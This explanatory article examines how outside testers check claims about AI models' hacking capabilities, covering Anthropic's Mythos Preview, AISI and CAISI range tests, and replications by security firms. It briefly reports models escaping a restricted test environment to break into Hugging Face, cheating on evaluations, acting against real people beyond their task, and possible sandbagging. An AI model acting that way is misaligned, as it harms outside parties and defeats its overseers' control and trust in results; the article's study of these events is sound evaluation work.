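# Independent replication of headline claims about dangerous AI capabilities

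## What these claims say and what it takes to check them

A *headline claim* is a widely reported public statement that an AI model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. AI companies, academic researchers and governments make such claims about hacking, biology and autonomous action. An *outside test* is any check of a headline claim by people who neither made the claim nor built the model. Outside tests range from rerunning a company's experiment to counting the software fixes that follow an announcement. How much a test can settle depends on exactly what the claim is.

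*Project Glasswing* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic on 7 April, announced that the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model generally, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organisations. It planned to charge these users once their free credits ran out, so it had a commercial interest in the claim. The same day, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), thought the restriction was necessary. Gary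 Marcus wrote "I feel that we were played" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*.

The two camps were partly arguing about different claims. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, objected that Anthropic had tested exploits with a browser defence switched off, that freely downloadable models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model improved only incrementally on its predecessors. These objections are all compatible with the flaws being real. TechCentral reported in May that Isaac Evans, whose company Semgrep sells security software, called the model "a real technical advance" and disputed only the wider response. A single announcement can contain several claims that need different evidence.

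### Five kinds of claim

An *existence claim* is a claim that the model did something once. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets anyone on the internet take full control of certain servers. The flaw has a CVE, a public identifier for a recognised vulnerability, and the source code is open, so a competent outsider can check that the flaw is real. It is harder to check the claim that the model found the flaw and wrote the exploit (the code that turns a flaw into an attack) with no human help after the first request, because that requires the log of the run. The lack of human help matters because, according to Carlini and colleagues, another company had already got an older Anthropic model to exploit the same flaw with human guidance.

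A *rate claim* is a claim that a model succeeds in some proportion of its attempts, so it requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. On a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. A total of 181 successes would be a rate of 72% if there were 250 attempts, but 20% if there were 900.

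The figure of "thousands" of serious flaws also depends on a rate. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and Anthropic extrapolated from that result. The extrapolation works if the 198 resemble the rest, which is doubtful because the company sent its highest-severity findings to reviewers first. The security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), complained of a "highlight reel" with no false-alarm rate. Carlini and colleagues partly answer this complaint. For memory errors, the main type they sought, an automatic tool detects the illegal memory access as it happens, and Firefox's developers confirmed all 112 flaws that the older model had reported to them. No such tool exists for flaws in a program's logic, so the complaint still applies to those.

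*Priority claims*, that a model is the first or only one to do something, are almost impossible to confirm, because that would require testing every serious rival with equal tools and effort, including models that other companies keep private. They are easy to refute, since one other model doing the same thing under the same conditions is enough. The Firefox comparison is between Mythos Preview and an earlier Anthropic model, so it supports "much better than its predecessor" but doesn't cover competitors. Aisle, a company that sells its own security tools, soon reported repeating many of the published examples with smaller public models.

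An *uplift claim* is about how much better people do at a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, but this anecdote lacks a comparison group. To confirm uplift, researchers need to compare similar people attempting the same task with and without the model, ideally assigned at random. A trial that finds no difference counts against the claim only if it had enough participants to detect a difference worth worrying about.

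The last type is the *absence claim*, that a model cannot do something. The April account also contains one, though few newspapers noticed it. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the remotely triggerable flaws it had found there. A single success would refute an absence claim, but how much the failures support it depends on how hard the testers tried and how many approaches they used.

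All five claims concern capability, which is separate both from a model's tendency to use a capability unprompted and from harm in the world. Thorsten Holz, a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, said in an interview for the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity* that to do harm, a real attacker must also choose a target, gain initial access, know the network and avoid detection. Tendency needs its own evidence, because a list of solved exercises would not have predicted what OpenAI models did in July 2026. They were working through ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing tasks that Holz helped to develop, in an environment with very restricted internet access. The models got out and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently in search of material that would help with the tasks.

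### Reproduction, replication and audit

Checking a claim can mean three things. *Reproduction* is getting the same result again from the claimant's own model, tasks and data. *Replication* is testing the same claim with new runs, tasks or people. In an *audit*, outsiders examine the claimant's records and methods, including failures the claimant did not publicize.

Reproducing the Firefox result would require access to Mythos Preview and the original set of flaws. A reproduction would catch miscounting, but it would not show whether the tasks were unusually easy, because it would use the same tasks. A replication on another browser's flaws could show that, but a different result could mean that the claim was wrong or that the new tasks were harder. Auditors could check the logs for human help and discarded attempts without running anything.

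None of the three requires publishing dangerous material. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the Association for Computing Machinery's scheme for grading research, which lets authors show proprietary material to reviewers without releasing it.

### Why the set-up changes the result

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Much of it happens in the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Anthropic's researchers used a simple scaffold for finding flaws. They put a program and its source code in a sealed environment where the model could run and debug it, and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They had the model rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain an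 interesting flaw, assigned separate copies of the model to different files, and used one more copy to filter out trivial reports.

They also ran it about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old error that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a sceptic who paid for fifty runs would miss it about 95% of the time, and might report in good faith that the claim did not replicate.

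Changing only the scaffold can reverse a result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites an early example, a test of exploiting one common type of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on 5% of the tasks. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it succeeded on 71% with a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

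The *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt at a task, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised budgets to between ten and a thousand times the usual level on tests in software, mathematics and medicine, and added earlier data on hacking tasks. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On several tests, scores kept rising at budgets well above those normally used in published evaluations.

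AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect for hacking. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about two hours; with 50 million, about fourteen hours. These figures use an 80% success rate, whereas the more common measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Tasks that take a person longer also take more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. On a set of medical questions, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit.

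Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a test that keeps its old cap will understate progress as well as ability. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, reports a test in which 117 of 171 subtasks reached the five-step limit without an answer.

Developers also count successes differently. Some report the share of tasks a model solves at least once in several attempts, while others report the share it solves on a single attempt. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. Both numbers are correct, but a table that lists one company's 89% beside another's 20% does not show which model is more capable.

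### What a failure can prove

One genuine success proves an existence claim (that a model can do something), however many other attempts fail. A success is genuine only if the model had no human help and had not memorised the answer. Anthropic switched to previously unknown flaws partly to rule out memorisation, since a model cannot have memorised a flaw nobody had found. Failures do not prove the opposite. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a catastrophic risk, argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one, because a better scaffold or further training may always reveal more.

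Some of this is plain arithmetic. Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate still compatible with ten failures, set that chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Zero successes in 10 runs allows a true success rate of up to about 26%. This is a one-sided 95% bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, ten straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five runs on each task under each set of conditions, and zero successes in five runs would allow a rate of up to about 45%. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 straight failures and below 1% after 299. For more than a few dozen runs with no successes, the bound is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

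Even a 1% success rate may be useful to an attacker, who can try hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once. The bound also applies only to the set-up that produced the failures. We can learn a good deal from thousands of failed scans about one model in one scaffold with one budget, but rather little about what a determined group could get from the same model with better tools. A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and repeating the same test does not solve that problem.

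### Who can look

Much of this assumes that outsiders can run the model or read the records. *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial by Holz in *Science*, argued that the most important findings about the leading models are also the hardest to verify. Holz cited reports that summer from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models under test had reached beyond their intended environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credited the companies for reporting this, but noted that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Outsiders depend on the companies even for Holz's own benchmark, ExploitGym. The companies run it themselves, in coordination with its developers, so the figure of 157 exploited flaws out of 898 for Mythos Preview comes from a test that academics helped to design but did not carry out.

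Jake Taylor (2026), who runs an AI company, contrasts such claims with mathematics in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. An OpenAI system had produced new mathematical results with proofs that anyone could check, whereas a report that a model broke into a network does not include the evidence readers would need to check it. Taylor calls the widening gap between what AI systems can do and what others can check "verification asymmetry".

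Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claims with the highest stakes are the hardest to reproduce. Outsiders can often rerun an ordinary benchmark, but a statement that testers found no dangerous help with weapons is usually reported in a paragraph of prose, without the test protocol or the reason for the chosen threshold. This ranking of claims is partly their own judgement. Their main example is the Mythos release, which they consider among the most cooperative disclosures now available, yet they find that third parties cannot reproduce its safety-relevant claims.

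Companies sometimes have a good reason to keep details secret. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the flaws were not yet fully patched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them. In the meantime, the company published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that doesn't reveal the contents but lets anyone confirm a match once the document is published. A match proves that Anthropic held a particular report in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the model worked alone.

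### Outcome labels

Five labels describe how a claim fares. A claim *held* if an outside test that could have contradicted it found what the claimant had reported. It *held in part* if only some of it was confirmed, for example if the flaws are real but other models find them too. A claim *failed* if the evidence contradicts it; an unsuccessful attempt with a weaker scaffold or a smaller budget is not enough. A claim was *found to be understated* if outsiders got more out of the model than the claimant had reported. This is a particular risk when a claim that a model lacks a capability rests on a small token budget. A claim is *not testable from outside* if outsiders lack the access they need to check it, which may change. For example, an exploit published only as a hash can't be tested until Anthropic releases the document behind it, which it has promised to do within 135 days of reporting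 the flaw to the people who must fix it.

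## Tests by government institutes with access to the model

AI companies let a few outsiders run models that are unavailable to everyone else. They give AISI, the UK institute, access to new models, sometimes before release, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI has no commercial interest in the results because it sells nothing, but it needs the companies' goodwill to keep its access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work, and the two institutes have tested some models together since 2024.

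Both institutes run new models on tasks they have already run on earlier ones. They built many of these tasks themselves and keep some private. This is replication rather than reproduction, because the company supplies the model but not the tasks. The company therefore can't pick tasks that suit its model, and the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers to private ones. If the tools and token budget also stay the same, a difference in scores probably reflects a difference between the models. But other researchers can't inspect the private tasks, so they have to rely on the institute's account of how hard those tasks are.

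AISI uses two kinds of hacking tests. In a *capture-the-flag task*, the model has to retrieve a hidden string from a target system, which usually tests one skill. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network where the model can safely try a multi-step attack. AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that those tasks were too simple to measure advanced systems and left out the monitoring that real defenders do, so the institute began to build its own ranges.

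### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic's announcement was mostly about finding flaws in real software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the related ability to break into practice systems and take over a simulated company. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI gave it about five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

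That percentage may depend on very few tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, used 70 tasks for comparisons over time, of which only eight were at expert level. If the April figure also came from about eight tasks, each one was worth about twelve percentage points.

The larger test was a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must take it over completely, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

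Much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps comes from its three complete runs. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in total, so its other seven runs averaged about 18, not far above the average for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had no complete runs. If the two models had been equally good, and three of the twenty runs had succeeded, all three would have been Mythos Preview's about one time in ten.

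Which model was first also depended a little on how many attempts each one had. Some older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, had only five runs at the full budget. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five runs about 17% of the time.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. More tokens might have helped, since its performance on the ranges was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. AISI's earlier paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models and also found no sign of levelling off, with each tenfold increase in computing adding roughly the same amount of progress.

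### The May retest and the limits of ten runs

A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI commented that notable jumps in capability "do not always require new model releases".

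Going from three successes to six looks like a doubling, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true success rates compatible with the result:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of successes, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. A true rate of 45% is compatible with both results.

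Two versions can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is better. Together the versions succeeded in nine of twenty runs. If they were equally good, chance alone would split nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones therefore neither establish nor rule out a jump between versions. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

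Cost need not prevent replication. AISI says a full-length range run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, 42 runs would cost about $18,000.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence of improvement. The April version might have been able to complete the range despite its failures, but the newer version did better on both ranges, which is more persuasive than either result alone.

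The small number of runs also makes it hard to rank companies. GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and trailed the May version by three successes, a gap too small to show which model is better. AISI's shorter tasks did not clearly separate them either, because both models scored near the maximum. The suite, which AISI also uses to estimate how fast hacking ability is doubling, has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens per task. These results are better evidence than the few complete range runs that both models had moved well ahead of their predecessors.

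### Networks without defenders

AISI said in April that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. In a real company, an intruder that set off alarms might lose access after the first few steps, but on the range it can continue. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The missing defenses make the model look more capable than it is, while the token limit makes it look less capable, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

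Some of the press treated the April test as confirmation of Anthropic's warnings, including Computing in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI had called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Computing mentioned the controlled conditions, but not that the test had no defenders. It also reported an open letter in which the UK government urged company boards to take cybersecurity more seriously.

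The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* explained the limits and judged that the results "at least partly support" Anthropic's decision to restrict the model. It also reported the view that the restrictions were overblown. Some critics, like Marcus, thought the improvement over earlier models was small, and some suspected that the real reason for the restrictions was marketing or a shortage of computing capacity.

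AISI did not test the claim that attracted most attention, the thousands of serious flaws in real software, so "confirmed" is too strong. But "overhyped" is hard to justify when the model was the first to take over the cyber range completely. The range results can't settle whether Anthropic's motive was marketing. XBOW, a company that sells offensive security testing, also tried the model and called it "a major advance", according to The Decoder's May article. But it found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Anthropic's broad claim of a large advance in hacking ability was partly right, since the advance was real, but within weeks a competitor had matched the number of takeovers that AISI reported in April.

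### Harder ranges and the models of autumn 2026

By July, AISI needed a network that was harder to break into, because The Last Ones was close to useless for comparing the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it on average, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

In one early test on a real system, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can help find real weaknesses in a defended system, but not what a model could do alone, because the institute's engineers and security staff were working with the models.

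Misbehaviour by the models then complicated the testing. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a count of solved tasks is hard to interpret without checking how the model solved them. In August, it disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its control of internet access and introduced live monitoring. AISI resumed most testing around the start of October.

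On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest range yet. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route for the attacker. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

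AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

The small samples matter less because the results are so lopsided. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 76% to 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost completed The Last Ones, never succeeded. The success counts can't distinguish the two Astra models, but the time and cost suggest an improvement. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in many headlines was the time of the fastest single run. As the news site Thesis9 pointed out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*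 (2026), some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range, although building a range and attacking it are different tasks.

Zero Energy was still an easier target than a well-run company in some respects. It had automated controls, but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The test therefore measured how well they could extend a foothold, and provided less evidence about whether they could gain one. AISI plans to test the two separately. The models also had no internet access during the test, unlike most real attackers.

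OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy. One criterion is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. AISI considers its results to support the rating. They confirm OpenAI's claim on this criterion to the extent that a network with no human defenders counts as hardened. The results do not show that OpenAI leads its competitors, because AISI had not yet run other companies' models on the range. They also do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol lacks the ability, since AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed that model's result.

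### Tests of Chinese models

In two other tests, CAISI instead examined how close Chinese models are to the best American ones. CAISI has no commercial interest in the result, but it is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported results that put its V4 Pro model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In a report released in May 2026, CAISI concluded that the model was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not drop those on which the model did well. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

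CAISI combined the tests with a method from educational measurement. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would be expected to succeed about 75% of the time.

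A single ability score hides how much DeepSeek V4 Pro's results varied by subject. The model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and was within a point of it on the science questions that CAISI had used to check its set-up. On difficult capture-the-flag tasks, it scored 32%, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5, though CAISI estimated the 32% from only some of the tasks. On a private programming test, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's claim of near-parity held in part, because it depended on which abilities the company chose to report, but CAISI's hacking result weakened it.

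AISI's July comparison is a partial check on CAISI. On the 70 shorter hacking tasks, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. The first gap is smaller than CAISI's eight months and the second is harder to express as a single number, but CAISI measured five fields and AISI only one. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated models with downloadable weights, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Both institutes still found a larger gap in hacking than DeepSeek's own figures suggest.

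In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to let anyone download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The model finished the range once in ten attempts, while the two most successful models had finished it six and seven times.

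The gap was wider in a second test, in which the institutes asked each model to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The best models wrote exploits that let them run any code they chose for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

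These results count against any claim that Kimi K3 had caught up with the best American models in hacking. But its one complete run is enough to show that a model intended for free download could take over AISI's simulated company, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

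## Repeating a published result with other models

In April 2026 most outsiders could not run Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had described in detail several of the software flaws the model found, and developers had already published fixes for them. Anyone could therefore give the same flawed code to a model they did have. This tests whether the ability was new or exclusive to Mythos Preview, which matters because restricting one model achieves little if freely downloadable ones can do the same work. It cannot show whether Mythos Preview did what Anthropic reported.

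Repeating a published result is difficult because the testers already know the answer. Mythos Preview started with a whole program and no indication of where a flaw was, or whether there was one. Testers repeating the discovery know the file, the function and the mistake, and have to decide how much of that to tell the model they are testing.

### Aisle's test of two flaws

The security company Aisle published its test within two days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the company's founder and chief scientist, took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and asked eight small or cheap models about each.

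For the FreeBSD flaw, Fort extracted the function that contained it. The function copies data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the data fits. Fort told the models that the function handled network data whose length the sender set, which brought them close to the answer. Each model replied once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

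The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and arises when the numbers that keep network data in order become so large that they wrap around to the beginning. GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole published explanation and proposed essentially the official repair, for which Fort gave it an A+. Kimi K2 got an A−. The other six models, graded from B+ down to F, failed by Fort's count, even though the prompt had told them to consider wraparound. The F went to Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

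Fort concluded that ability in this field is "jagged", with no model best at everything, and that much of the work of finding flaws was already widely accessible. He acknowledged the main limitation, which is that the models received the right function and some hints, so their scores are an upper bound on what they would do in an unguided search. The Decoder ran a less cautious headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, but its article said that the tests did not cast doubt on the model's overall performance.

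### The repaired-code control

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The mistake was usually to treat the length as possibly negative, when FreeBSD stores it as a type of number that cannot be negative.

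The control changes what the original result means, because a model that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have passed the first test. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called both versions vulnerable in every run, so their success on the flawed code is no evidence that they could tell it from the repaired code. GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run, but only three of those runs were on the repaired code, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 63%.

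False alarms matter so much because flaws are rare. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and that a model catches all ten but also raises an alarm on two thirds of the sound ones:

real alarms = 10

false alarms = 9,990 × 2/3 = 6,660

share of alarms that are real = 10 / 6,670 ≈ 0.15%

A function picked at random would have a 0.10% chance of being flawed, so the model would hardly have narrowed the search. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

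This calculation probably overstates the problem, because repaired code is harder to judge than ordinary safe code. The repaired FreeBSD function differs from the flawed one by a single check, and it still copies untrusted data into a small buffer. Most operating system functions do nothing that looks so dangerous. *PatchCon* (2026), a paper on training models to detect flaws, treats repaired functions as "hard negatives", the safe examples that a detector most easily confuses with unsafe ones. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models and found that fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both the flawed and the repaired version of the same code. Fort also suspected that the prompt had encouraged the models to report something. The rate on ordinary code is therefore probably well below two thirds, but the control did not measure it.

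### What the hints were worth

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, varied the amount of help given to five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Several were stronger than the models in Aisle's test. Each model was given the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the function, with eight runs per flaw at each step.

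When the models were given the whole file, their main finding was the right function in only 3 of 80 runs, so a person following up the main finding would nearly always have started in the wrong place. In another 18 runs, the right function appeared as a lesser finding or after something else had been reported first.

Given only the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained how the FreeBSD flaw worked in all 16 runs. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the three components in every run and all three in one, while Gemini missed the flaw in all eight runs. In one run, DeepSeek R1 mentioned all three components but concluded that the code was safe, so grading answers by keywords can be misleading.

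Choosing the function was therefore a very large hint. Semgrep's summary, that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", fits the whole-file results better than the results for the FreeBSD function, which two models got right every time without a description of the flaw. But Semgrep did not test the models on repaired functions, so those successes have the same weakness as Aisle's.

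Semgrep also said, without scoring this step, that models reliably find a flaw once they have a precise description of how it works, and that Aisle had given its models such a description. Aisle's prompts revealed less than a full description would, and most of the models it tested failed on OpenBSD anyway, so its test falls somewhere between giving models only the function and describing the flaw to them.

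Semgrep's whole-file failures also don't show that Mythos Preview is better. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%. Anthropic had run Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, and outsiders don't know how often it would have succeeded in eight runs with Semgrep's simple prompt.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used a different scaffold and got a different result. The model first divided a file into chunks, then separate copies each examined one chunk, consulting the rest of the code as needed. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, reported that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs. The same model had missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three of its runs with Vidoc's scaffold. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography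 library, in every run, but got only partial results on flaws in two other programs.

Vidoc still chose the file, and it did not report how many false alarms the other chunks produced. The FreeBSD file alone had 42 chunks. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) counted more of what the models reported, including real flaws that were not the target. Given the right file for each of six flaws, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The paper concluded that the public evidence could not separate the effect of the model's ability from the effects of its scaffold and search budget.

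### Searching without the answer

Many of Aisle's critics objected to the use of isolated code. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one reader compared the task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw" rather than finding it in a haystack. Fort answered that Anthropic's scaffold also narrows the search before the model looks closely, so a small model in a good system would be given equally well-selected code. His argument is reasonable, but Aisle's first test did not include such a system.

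A week after the announcement, Fort's *System Over Model* described a scanner that has a cheap model write a short briefing on every file, uses a second request to look for flaws, and then puts each suspected flaw through several rounds of sceptical review. Fort tried it with six models, three times each, on the full file containing the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file.

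Three of those models had also been in the repaired-code control. The scaffold reduced their false alarms, raising correct verdicts on repaired code from 5 of 9 to 8 of 9, but it also reduced their detections of the flaw from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9. The new figures count only false alarms about this flaw, not any others in the same file.

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review, and Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Several were real and previously unfixed, and a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one of them by the time the article appeared. Model use for the whole project cost less than $100. A cheap model in a simple scaffold can therefore help to find unknown flaws without being told where to look. But Fort did not say what share of the reviewed findings were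 real, and did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

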